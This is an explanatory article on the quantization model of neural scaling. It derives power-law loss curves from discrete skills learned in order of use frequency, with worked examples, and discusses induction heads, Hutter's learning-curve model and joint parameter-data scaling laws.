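# The quantization model of neural scaling: discrete skills learned in order of how often they are used

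## The puzzle: smooth average error, sudden new skills

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory about why neural networks improve so regularly as they grow. A network makes a smaller average error when it has more adjustable numbers, more training data or a longer training run, and over a wide range the error falls along one simple curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of very many small jumps. On their account, a network learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill, each of which it either has or lacks, and it learns the most useful ones first. They mainly study language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

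### Loss and training

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 for the true token gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, 1/1024 gives 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives no loss. If the model gives the true tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, the losses are 1, 1, 2 and 4 bits, and the average loss is 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and measure the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

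Researchers usually report the average loss over a large body of text held back from training. This loss never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The loss floor is the part that no amount of learning removes.

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, from a few thousand in a toy network to many billions in a large language model. Training starts from random values and proceeds in steps. At each step the training algorithm computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. In single-epoch training every batch is new, so more data means more steps. In multi-epoch training the network trains on the same data repeatedly, so the number of steps increases without adding distinct samples, and the network may begin to memorise its training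 text.

Developers have mostly trained language models with a single pass over an enormous corpus. According to Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, that is changing because computing power is growing faster than the supply of human text. Any theory of scaling therefore has to cover both single and repeated passes.

### Power laws and Zipf's law

A power law makes one quantity proportional to a fixed power of another. For the loss L and the number of parameters N it reads

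L ∝ N^(−α_N),

where the exponent α_N sets how fast the loss falls. A tenfold increase in N multiplies L by the same factor wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = constant − α_N log N, which is the equation of a straight line. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is thus a straight line with slope −α_N, and researchers normally plot scaling results this way. (Where the loss floor is large enough to matter, the law describes the loss above the floor.)

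The exponents for language models are small. Michaud and colleagues measured α_N ≈ 0.083 on six models of Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained at different sizes. The seventh and largest model they tested did not follow the trend, and they left it out of the fit. With this exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 17 per cent, and halving the loss requires about 4,200 times as many parameters.

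Word frequencies also roughly follow a power law. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised the observation that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. On logarithmic axes, a plot of frequency against rank is close to a straight line with slope −1. The distribution has a long tail of rare words. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the rule exactly, the 100 most common words would make up a little under half of running text, and the other 49,900 would make up the rest. People call such distributions Zipfian, even when the exponent is somewhat different or the items aren't words.

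### A smooth curve and abrupt abilities

Average loss is predictable enough that developers fit scaling laws on small training runs and use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. But a falling loss does not make clear what the model is learning, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out.

Individual abilities often improve far less smoothly. Arithmetic is the usual example. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that a model's success at it can change abruptly with size while the overall loss keeps to its trend. Michaud and colleagues give the prompt "2534 + 7261 =" as a case where memorising is of little use. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and few will have appeared in training with their sum. A model needs some procedure for addition, and it is at least plausible that it either has a working one or doesn't. Some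 researchers attribute part of this abruptness to how tests are scored, but arithmetic is not the only case, and for one simpler skill the evidence includes the network's internal parts.

The skill is repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, analysed 34 transformers, the standard architecture for language models, over the course of training. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads, called induction heads, learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If A was followed by B and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token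 a record of the token before it. The induction head then searches for the record that matches the current token. Because the two heads must be in different layers, a one-layer model cannot contain both.

Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model uses earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, the difference stayed under 0.15 nats (about 0.2 bits) for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats (about 0.6 bits) by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training run. One-layer models did not form induction heads and showed little of the improvement.

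The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book shows the change token by token. "Dursleys" occurs several times, and after the transition the model completes "Durs" with "leys" far more confidently than before. But because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", the model now predicts it again when "Mrs Potter" first appears, and its loss on "Potter" rises. The new skill therefore lowers the average loss but makes some predictions worse.

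The evidence ties the skill firmly to the heads in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads, the models lost most of their ability to learn from context, and when they changed the architecture so that a single layer could implement the rule, one-layer models acquired it too. For large models, the evidence is that the skill and the heads appear at about the same time, sometimes based on only 15 snapshots of the training run. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a broader change, such as the network learning to combine its layers at all, might cause both.

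Smaller experiments since then have reproduced the jump under cleaner conditions. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), transformers trained on an artificial task suddenly reached near-zero loss and 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction circuits formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that on a minimal version of the task the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the wait.

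### Many small jumps

Induction is unusual because its arrival shows up on the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues found a small bump there, the only place where the curve departed from its steadily flattening shape. Repeated names and phrases are so common in text that a skill for handling them moves the average. The researchers remark that the arrival of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the same curve. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 requires addition, and that learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 10 bits to zero. The average loss then falls by 0.0001 bits, too little to notice on a chart.

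Michaud and colleagues propose that predicting text takes an enormous number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which matters for only a small share of the tokens. When a network acquires one of them, the loss on that share drops sharply while the loss elsewhere stays the same, so the average loss falls only slightly. Because networks acquire different skills at different points in training, or at different sizes, these small drops add up to a smooth decline. To explain why the decline follows a power law, Michaud and colleagues also assume that the frequencies with which skills are used follow a Zipfian law, as word frequencies do, with a few skills used constantly and most very rarely.

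Evidence that a network learns skills suddenly has to come from its performance on individual skills or tokens. A smooth average error curve is not evidence of this by itself, because a network that improved gradually at everything would also produce one.

### Nanda's conjecture

Neel Nanda had put forward much of the idea a year earlier in his post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. Nanda linked this to what he called phase changes, in which the loss plateaus, falls rapidly, then plateaus again.

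He also offered a reason to expect that shape. The parts of a circuit such as the induction pair are useless without each other. Early in training each part is crude, so improving any one barely helps, and training pushes the parameters only weakly in that direction. As the parts form, each makes the others more useful, and progress speeds up until the circuit is complete.

If most of what a model does comes from circuits of this kind, phase changes should be everywhere. In a section labeled as speculation, Nanda predicted that they are, and that the overall loss curve is "the sum of many tiny phase changes at different points in training". He also suggested that scaling laws might reflect the statistics of how circuits are distributed, which is close to the claim that Michaud and colleagues later turned into a model. Nanda's evidence came from toy problems. In one, a network reads a sequence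 containing exactly one number of 10 or more and must output that number at the end. The solution consists of ten separate rules, one for each possible number, and each rule had its own phase change. He left open whether the same holds in large language models, and marked the extension beyond toy settings as more speculative. Michaud and colleagues cite Nanda's conjecture and the induction-head study as strong influences on their work.

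More direct support came later from Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), who looked for jumps that the average conceals in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They followed the loss on individual examples through training and grouped examples whose losses changed at the same time. Because one example may benefit from several skills that arrive at different times, they also split each example's loss into parts due to the parameters moving in particular directions. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the unsplit loss recovered the digit positions, and grouping by the split loss also recovered the skill of carrying. They report interpretable groups in a model of English text too, and present the work as support for Nanda's speculation.

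Sudden changes can occur even when the average loss falls smoothly, but this doesn't show that each change is a single skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) argues that a sudden transition on a task isn't enough to distinguish a single reusable computation from several partial ones that came together. This matters because Michaud and colleagues claim that their units are indivisible, not just that they are learned suddenly.

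### Why "quanta"

Such a unit is called a quantum (plural quanta). Michaud and colleagues define it as an indivisible module of computation that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or, more generally, corresponds to some basic skill. They borrowed the word from physics, where Max Planck, trying to explain the light that hot bodies give off, assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The chunks are so small that energy seems continuous on everyday scales, much as the loss curve seems continuous when the steps that make it up are tiny. Unlike Planck's chunks, which are all the same size at a given frequency of light, the quanta of a prediction problem differ greatly in how much they lower the loss. In a short conference talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) said that calling the idea the quantization hypothesis was a little grandiose.

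The word "quantization" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it ordinarily refers to storing a network's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. Michaud and colleagues suggest "knowledge quantization" or "skill quantization" where the meaning might be unclear.

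## From three assumptions to a power law

Michaud and colleagues derive the power law from three assumptions, QH1, QH2 and QH3. Together they call these the Quantization Hypothesis, and they describe them as informal conjectures.

### The three hypotheses

QH1 is the assumption that many natural prediction problems break down into a list of discrete quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. The network's loss depends only on which quanta it has learned. Under this assumption, a large network can't simply do everything a little better than a small one. Skills can't be half-learned either, so a network whose arithmetic improves steadily must be learning several quanta in turn, perhaps one for each digit position. Michaud and colleagues think QH1 is probably their riskiest assumption. Language models typically improve gradually, and they concede that a smooth underlying process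 might be the simpler explanation.

Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and ranking them from most to least useful gives the quanta sequence. Under QH2, an optimally trained network learns the quanta in this order, and a larger network or a longer training run only gets further down the list. Two well-trained networks with the same loss therefore have the same skills, and a large network keeps a small one's methods rather than replacing them. Twenty quanta can be present or absent in 1,048,576 combinations, but a fixed learning order allows only 21 of them, so a single number n, the count of learned quanta, is enough to describe the network.

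According to QH3, the use frequency p_k of the k-th quantum falls as a power of its rank k. The use frequency is the share of prediction samples on which the quantum helps, where a sample is one token to predict together with the text before it.

Without QH3, the loss would still fall in steps, but the curve could have almost any shape. Suppose the frequencies halved at each rank: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A network with ten quanta would lack the necessary skill on only one sample in 1,024, and each further quantum would halve the remaining error. On logarithmic axes, that curve would keep getting steeper. If there were instead a thousand equally frequent quanta, each would remove the same amount of error, and the loss would fall along a straight line on ordinary axes.

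### The derivation

The power law for the frequencies is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1), with α > 0.

The divisor, 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + …, is the Riemann zeta function at α + 1, and it makes the frequencies add up to 1. The Zipf exponent α + 1 has to exceed 1 because otherwise the sum is infinite. The exact form of Zipf's law, with an exponent of 1, is the borderline case and cannot hold on an infinite list.

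Now suppose that the average loss on the samples that use a quantum is b before the network learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the samples that use one of them and b on all the others:

L_n = a (p_1 + … + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

This line uses the assumption that each sample needs only one quantum. The formula sorts the samples into separate groups, one for each quantum, and weights the loss on each group by the group's size. A sample that needed two quanta would belong to two groups. Michaud and colleagues call samples that depend on one quantum "monogenic" and samples that depend on several "polygenic", borrowing the terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene.

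Since b = a + (b − a) and the frequencies add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

As n grows, the bracketed sum shrinks to zero, so the loss floor L∞ equals a. The reducible loss is the gain per quantum, b − a, multiplied by the share of samples whose quantum the network has not yet learned.

To estimate that share, picture each frequency as a bar of width 1. The total area of the bars beyond rank n is close to the area under a smooth curve, which an integral gives:

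p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ (1/ζ(α+1)) ∫_n^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

L_n − L∞ ≈ [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^(−α),

and so L_n − L∞ ∝ n^(−α). The integral slightly overestimates the sum. At α = 0.4 the error is 2 per cent after 10 quanta and 0.2 per cent after 100.

The exponent drops from α + 1 to α because the rare quanta are numerous. There are n quanta between rank n and rank 2n, each with a frequency of order n^(−(α+1)), so together they account for a share of about n × n^(−(α+1)) = n^(−α).

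Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) give a stricter version of the argument for a simplified network in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They built the skills into their model as ready-made functions that never apply to the same input, so training only sets how strongly each one acts. With unlimited data and training time, a model that contains the N most frequent skills has no error on those and full error on the rest. They prove that its loss falls as N^(−α), with explicit constants and error bounds. They use squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the result does not depend on how language models measure loss. But they give the model the most frequent skills from the start, so for model size they assume the order in QH2 rather than derive it.

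### Worked numbers

Michaud and colleagues use α = 0.4 in their main experiment on artificial data. With that value, ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, so the most frequent quantum is needed for 32 per cent of samples, the tenth for 1.3 per cent and the hundredth for 0.05 per cent. If a = 0 and b = 1 bit, the formula for the loss becomes 0.805 × n^(−0.4) bits. The table compares this with the loss for α = 0.083, the parameter exponent of the Pythia models.

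| Quanta learned | Loss in bits, α = 0.4 | Loss in bits, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

At α = 0.4, every tenfold increase in the number of quanta removes 60 per cent of the remaining loss.

If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the parameter exponent also applies to quanta. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as many quanta, which is about 5.7 times as many at α = 0.4 and about 4,200 times as many at the Pythia exponent. At the Pythia exponent, a network with a billion quanta would still have 17 per cent of the loss it started with, because the frequencies fall so slowly with rank that most of the error always lies in rarely used skills.

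Michaud and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.083 to the average loss, but the derivation concerns only the loss above the floor. Suppose the average loss is 3 bits and the floor is 1 bit. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the average by 17 per cent, to about 2.5 bits, so the loss above the floor falls from 2 bits to about 1.5. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Nobody knows the floor for natural text precisely, so the measured figure is better read as a lower estimate of the exponent in the theory.

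The derivation also assumes an endless list of quanta, which matters a lot at small exponents. At α = 0.1, each tenfold increase in n cuts the loss by 21 per cent if the list is endless. If the list stops at 50,000, going from 100 quanta to 1,000 cuts the loss by 44 per cent, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by 64 per cent. The loss curve on logarithmic axes bends downwards because the network is running out of quanta to learn. Nam and colleagues saw this bend in the loss over training time when they simulated their model with 50,000 skills at this exponent. Correcting for the finite list brought the prediction much closer to the simulation.

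### Unequal gains

The basic model assumes the same gain from learning each quantum. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues let the loss before learning a quantum, b_k, and the loss after, a_k, vary with the quantum's rank k. The reducible loss is then the sum of (b_k − a_k) p_k over the quanta the network has not learned, so it depends on b_k and a_k only through their difference.

In one variant, b_k = −log p_k and a_k = 0. The idea is that each quantum serves to predict one particular token. A network without the quantum ignores the context and guesses from how common each token is, which costs it −log p_k, and a network with the quantum predicts the token perfectly. Rare quanta then bring larger gains. At α = 0.4 the first quantum saves 1.6 bits on each sample that uses it, and the hundredth saves 10.9. The sum becomes

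L_n ≈ A n^(−α) + B n^(−α) log n,

where A = (1 + α + α log ζ(α+1)) / (α² ζ(α+1)) and B = (α+1) / (α ζ(α+1)).

The logarithmic term grows relative to the other term, and at α = 0.4 it is the larger of the two from the 28th quantum onwards, so Michaud and colleagues are not strictly right that it can be ignored at very large n. The slope of the curve on logarithmic axes does approach −α, but slowly. At α = 0.4 the slope is −0.30 after a thousand quanta and −0.34 after a million. At α = 0.083 it is only about −0.048 after a million, so reading the exponent off the curve there would give little more than half the true value.

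In the other variant, the loss before learning is again −log p_k, but the loss afterwards is −log(C p_k) for some constant C greater than 1. Learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by C, so the gain is log C for every quantum. Up to the integral approximation, the result is exactly a power law plus a constant. Since no probability can exceed 1, C can be at most 1/p_1. At α = 0.4 this limit is about 3.1, so learning a quantum can reduce the loss by at most about 1.6 bits.

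Gains that scatter without any trend do no harm. If some quanta save 1 bit and others 5, but rare quanta save as much on average as common ones, the average gain takes the place of b − a and the exponent stays at α. A trend is another matter. Suppose the gain falls with rank as k^(−β). Each missing quantum then contributes in proportion to k^(−(α+1)) × k^(−β), and the same integral as before gives

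L_n − L∞ ∝ n^(−(α+β)),

provided that α + β is positive. A negative β means that rarer quanta are worth more on each use, and it makes the curve shallower.

The curve of average loss determines only the sum α + β, however precisely we measure it. An exponent of 0.083 could come from α = 0.083, with every quantum saving the same number of bits per use, or from α = 0.4 and β = −0.317, with the thousandth quantum saving about nine times as many bits per use as the first. The most common quantum is used on 8 per cent of samples in the first case and 32 per cent in the second. Testing QH3 therefore requires an independent estimate of how often a network uses its quanta, or of how much each one saves.

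A power law in the loss may not even require a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws when the data's correlations had no power-law structure. So QH1 to QH3, together with the assumptions about gains, are enough to produce the curve, but the curve is weak evidence that QH1 to QH3 are true.

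### Several quanta per sample

Most tokens probably need more than one skill, and whether the derivation still holds depends on how the skills combine. If each quantum lowers the loss by its own fixed amount regardless of the others, the derivation is almost unchanged. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the reducible loss is still frequency times gain, summed over the missing quanta. The frequencies no longer add up to 1, since one sample may count towards several of them, but this only changes the constant in front of the power law.

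Skills that work only together are harder to fit into the model. To complete a sum written out in French, a network needs both addition and the French number words, and either one alone may be of little use. Suppose every sample needs two quanta, drawn independently according to the frequencies p_k, and the loss on a sample stays at 1 bit until the network has both. At α = 0.4 the average loss is then about 0.24 bits after 100 quanta and 0.10 after 1,000, roughly double the earlier figures. The exponent over that range is 0.38, close to 0.4, because the network lacks at least one needed quantum for few samples and both for hardly any. At α = 0.083 the network lacks both for many samples even after learning a million quanta, and the measured exponent between a thousand and a million quanta would be about 0.06.

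Real text presumably mixes these ways of combining. The solvable model doesn't help here because, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot represent non-linear interactions between skills.

### Learning out of order

QH2 describes optimally trained networks, but actual training may not learn quanta in the ideal order. In the basic model, the reducible loss is (b − a) times the share of samples whose quantum is missing, whichever quanta those are, so we can calculate how much a departure from that order raises the loss.

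If a network learns quanta in random order, its loss no longer follows a power law. For example, with 1,000 quanta, α = 0.4 and a gain of 1 bit each, a network that has learned the 100 most frequent quanta has a loss of about 0.08 bits. A network that has learned 100 at random has an expected loss of 0.9 bits, and its expected loss falls linearly as it learns more.

Smaller departures matter much less if they are near the boundary between known and unknown quanta. On the endless list, a network with the first 100 quanta has a loss of 0.13 bits. Replacing quantum 50 with quantum 101 adds 0.0008 bits. Replacing quantum 1 with quantum 101 adds 0.32 bits, which more than triples the loss.

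The boundary between learned and unlearned quanta can also be blurred at every scale. Suppose a network knows all quanta up to some rank m, a random half of those between m and 4m, and none beyond. At α = 0.4, its loss is 14 per cent higher than that of a network that learned the same number of quanta in strict order. This percentage is the same for every m, so on logarithmic axes the line shifts upwards but keeps its slope. The power law therefore holds even if quanta are learned only roughly in order, with the blurred range growing in proportion to the number learned.

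Gaps among the common quanta are more serious. If a network never learns 5 per cent of the quanta, chosen at random from the whole list, its expected loss is 0.17 bits once it has reached rank 100, 0.10 at rank 1,000 and 0.05 at rank 1,000,000. The curve flattens out near 0.05 bits, so it looks like a curve with a higher loss floor.

There is some evidence that networks can learn skills out of order of frequency even in very simple settings. Nam and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on five artificial skills and found that a network with too few neurons for all five occasionally learned a rarer skill instead of a more frequent one. They suspect that the random starting values sometimes favour the rarer skill.

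Difficulty can also change the order of learning. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a quantum's priority is its use frequency divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. If difficulty varies within limits and is unrelated to frequency, it blurs the order as described above, and the exponent α does not change. If difficulty rises steadily with rank, the order stays the same, but each new quantum takes more resources to learn than the last. The loss as a function of n is then unchanged, but it falls more slowly with parameters or training time.

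## How many skills a given network, dataset or training run can learn

Researchers can't directly count n, the number of learned quanta, so they need rules that convert what they can count (parameters, training samples and training steps) into n. Michaud and colleagues give one rule for each resource, as a possible mechanism separate from the three hypotheses.

### Parameters

Suppose again that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that the network has all the data and training time it can use. A network with N parameters then has room for about n = N/C quanta, and

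L − L∞ ∝ (N/C)^(−α) ∝ N^(−α).

The parameter exponent α_N therefore equals α, whatever the value of C. An architecture that stored each quantum in half as many parameters would lower the whole line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope.

### Training data

Even a network with ample capacity cannot learn a skill that very few of its training samples use. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if at least τ training samples use it, with the same threshold τ for every quantum. This assumption has a precedent in the algorithmic tasks that produce grokking, where a small network needs a minimum number of examples before it learns the general rule.

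A training set of D samples contains about D p_k samples that use quantum k. The rarest quantum that the network can learn is the one for which D p_n = τ. Putting in the power law for p_n and solving for n gives

n = [D / (τ ζ(α+1))]^(1/(α+1)).

Since the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), it follows that

L − L∞ ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)),

and so α_D = α/(α+1). Here D counts distinct samples.

With α = 0.4 and τ = 100, a quantum reaches the threshold in a million samples if at least one sample in 10,000 uses it, and the formula gives n ≈ 320. In ten million samples, one use in 100,000 is enough, and n rises to about 1,660. If the loss on a sample falls from 1 bit to zero when the network learns the relevant quantum, this tenfold increase in data cuts the average loss by 48 per cent, from 0.080 bits to 0.041. A tenfold increase in parameters would cut it by 60 per cent. Extra data reduces the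 loss by less because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so doubling n takes 2^(α+1) times as many samples, or about 2.6 times at α = 0.4.

Doubling the threshold τ has the same effect as halving the number of samples, and the exponent stays the same. According to the formula, α_D is always smaller than α_N and less than 1. The difference is slight at the small exponents of language models. If α is 0.083, α_D should be 0.077.

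### Training steps

In single-epoch training, a network may run out of time to learn a skill even though the text contains many examples of it. At each step, the gradient (the direction in which training shifts the parameters) is an average over the batch. If only a share p_k of the samples use quantum k, only that share pushes the network towards learning it. Michaud and colleagues therefore suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T n^(α+1), so S steps are enough for

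n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1))

quanta. The reducible loss then falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), and α_S = α/(α+1), the same as α_D. With α = 0.4 and T = 100, the hundredth quantum takes about 63,000 steps and the thousandth about 1.6 million.

The exponents for dataset size and training time agree for different reasons. More passes over the same text can help a network limited by training time, but not one limited by the number of examples. The assumption that learning time grows as 1/p_k is also only a first guess. In the experiment on artificial data, learning time grew somewhat more slowly than that, and the loss fell faster than the formula predicts.

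### Hutter's model

Michaud and colleagues say the closest earlier work to theirs is probably Marcus Hutter's model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Hutter wanted to explain why the error of large networks falls much more slowly than D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), the normal rates for a model with a fixed number of unknowns to estimate. Which of the two rates applies depends on how one measures the error. Hutter conjectured that any explanation needs data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

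He then built the simplest model he could think of with this property. Each sample has one feature from an endless list, and the feature fixes the correct label. The learner keeps a table of every feature it has seen, with its label, and makes an error only when a feature is new. In the notation used here, the expected error after D samples is

p_1 (1 − p_1)^D + p_2 (1 − p_2)^D + …

Each term is the probability that the next sample has feature k, multiplied by the probability that none of the first D samples had it. For rare features, (1 − p_k)^D is close to e^(−D p_k), which is almost 0 when the expected number of appearances, D p_k, is large and almost 1 when it is far below 1. The transition is near p_k = 1/D, which is the condition D p_n = τ with τ = 1. With Zipfian frequencies, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent as in the quantization model.

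The shape of the learning curve depends on the feature frequencies. If m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, a much steeper power law than those of large networks. The main thesis of *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) is that the same learner produces an exponential curve in one environment and a power law in another. The paper treats Hutter's theory and the quantization model as the same result.

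Hutter also tried the model on real word frequencies, using the first 20,469 words of a book. The error curve for a word-classification task was close to a power law at moderate dataset sizes D, then fell faster because the book has a finite vocabulary. He also examined the effect of unreliable labels, such as the next word in a text. For losses such as cross-entropy, they add a loss floor and a term that shrinks as 1/D, which soon becomes negligible compared with the more slowly shrinking power-law term.

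Hutter did not treat model size or compute, and he said he did not know whether the relation between the two exponents was an artefact of his model. The quantization model gives the same relation, but this does not settle the question, because both models assume a list of separate items with a threshold.

### What the threshold changes

If one example is enough to learn a quantum, the learning order depends on chance. With α = 0.4, τ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the formula gives n ≈ 320. The 200th quantum appears about 1.9 times on average, but is absent from roughly 14 per cent of such datasets. The thousandth appears 0.2 times on average, yet about 18 per cent of datasets contain it. Many learners will therefore have some rare quanta and lack more common ones, which goes against the order of learning that QH2 assumes.

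Now take τ = 100 and a million samples, so the formula gives the same n. On average, 193 samples use the 200th quantum, with a standard deviation of 14, and 20 use the 1,000th. A network is practically certain to learn the 200th quantum and not the 1,000th.

The reducible loss also varies less between datasets when τ = 100, typically differing from the average over many datasets by under 0.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent when τ = 1. This supports Michaud and colleagues' remark that a threshold well above 1 lowers the variance of the scaling curve, but the difference is modest. Most of the noise in Hutter's raw curves comes from testing the learner on one prediction at a time, which is either right or wrong. Hutter showed that averaging the errors over a run removes most of this noise, so a single run is enough for a smooth curve.

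A better reason to prefer a high threshold is that a skill such as addition is a rule, which a learner has to infer from many cases, whereas it can memorise a label from one example. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's features with data generated by hidden layers of rules. In such data, a learner can infer the lowest rules only once it has enough samples to distinguish the correlations they produce.

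### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed batch size, the computation a training run needs is roughly proportional to W = N × S, the number of parameters times the number of steps. In the quantization model, the number of quanta a network can learn, n, is the smaller of N/C and (S/T)^(1/(α+1)), so any parameters or steps beyond those needed to reach the lower limit are wasted.

The best split makes the two limits equal. To learn n quanta with nothing left over, a run needs N = C n parameters and S = T n^(α+1) steps. Multiplying these gives

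W = C T n^(α+2),

so n ∝ W^(1/(α+2)) and

L − L∞ ∝ W^(−α/(α+2)).

At α = 0.4 the compute exponent is 0.17, so ten times as much computation cuts the reducible loss by 32 per cent. The best allocation uses 2.6 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as many steps. Moderate errors in this allocation have a fairly small effect. A run with twice the ideal number of parameters and half the steps has a reducible loss 22 per cent above the best, and one with half the parameters and twice the steps is 32 per cent above it.

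The best split also implies that S ∝ N^(α+1), where S is the number of training steps and N is the number of parameters. If α is about 0.08, as the raw exponents of language models suggest, steps should grow only slightly faster than parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) similarly recommends increasing model size and training tokens at comparable rates. This agreement is only weak evidence for the quantization model, since any theory in which the loss falls about equally fast with parameters and with data leads to similar advice.

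### A joint law for parameters and data

Taken literally, the rule that the tighter limit decides has a strange consequence. Once a network is large enough for its dataset, adding parameters does nothing at all, and the loss curve has a sharp corner. Xu and colleagues replaced the corner with a smooth bend. They started from an essay that Michaud published in 2026, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, and added the two constraints as reciprocals:

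1/n = A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)).

Here A and B are constants, and D is the number of distinct training tokens. If data is unlimited, the second term disappears and n is proportional to N. If the network is unlimited, n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), as in the threshold argument. Since the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), the joint law is

L = L∞ + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α.

Xu and colleagues call this the Quanta law. Nothing in the three hypotheses requires this particular way of combining the limits, so they also tried a version with an adjustable bend, SoftQ:

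L = L∞ + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

SoftQ is the same as the Quanta law when ρ = 1 and approaches the sharp rule as ρ grows. If parameters alone and data alone would each allow 1,000 quanta, the sharp rule gives 1,000, the Quanta law gives 500, and SoftQ gives about 420 with ρ = 0.8, which is about the value Xu and colleagues found on their own runs.

They compared these laws with the one that Hoffmann and colleagues use, usually known as the Chinchilla law after the model in their study. It adds a parameter term and a data term to a loss floor:

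L = L∞ + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Because the terms are separate, extra data should benefit a small network as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 runs, with networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. For each run they tuned the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising). The benefit of extra data instead grew with network size. On their fitted SoftQ curve, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest.

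The table gives each law's root-mean-square error in the same units as the loss, which was between 3.3 and 3.6 for the networks trained on 100 million tokens. Xu and colleagues also included a law from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that accounts for text becoming less useful as it is repeated. The last column uses separate runs by Kim and colleagues, who study training on a fixed dataset with ample computing power.

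| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | 400-million-token runs, predicted from the rest | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and still beats both rival laws that do not come from the theory. This is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same quantity. It is weaker evidence that this quantity is a count of discrete skills, because the laws contain only the total n and would look the same if n were continuous. Xu and colleagues also did not test the relation α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1), since the joint laws assume it.

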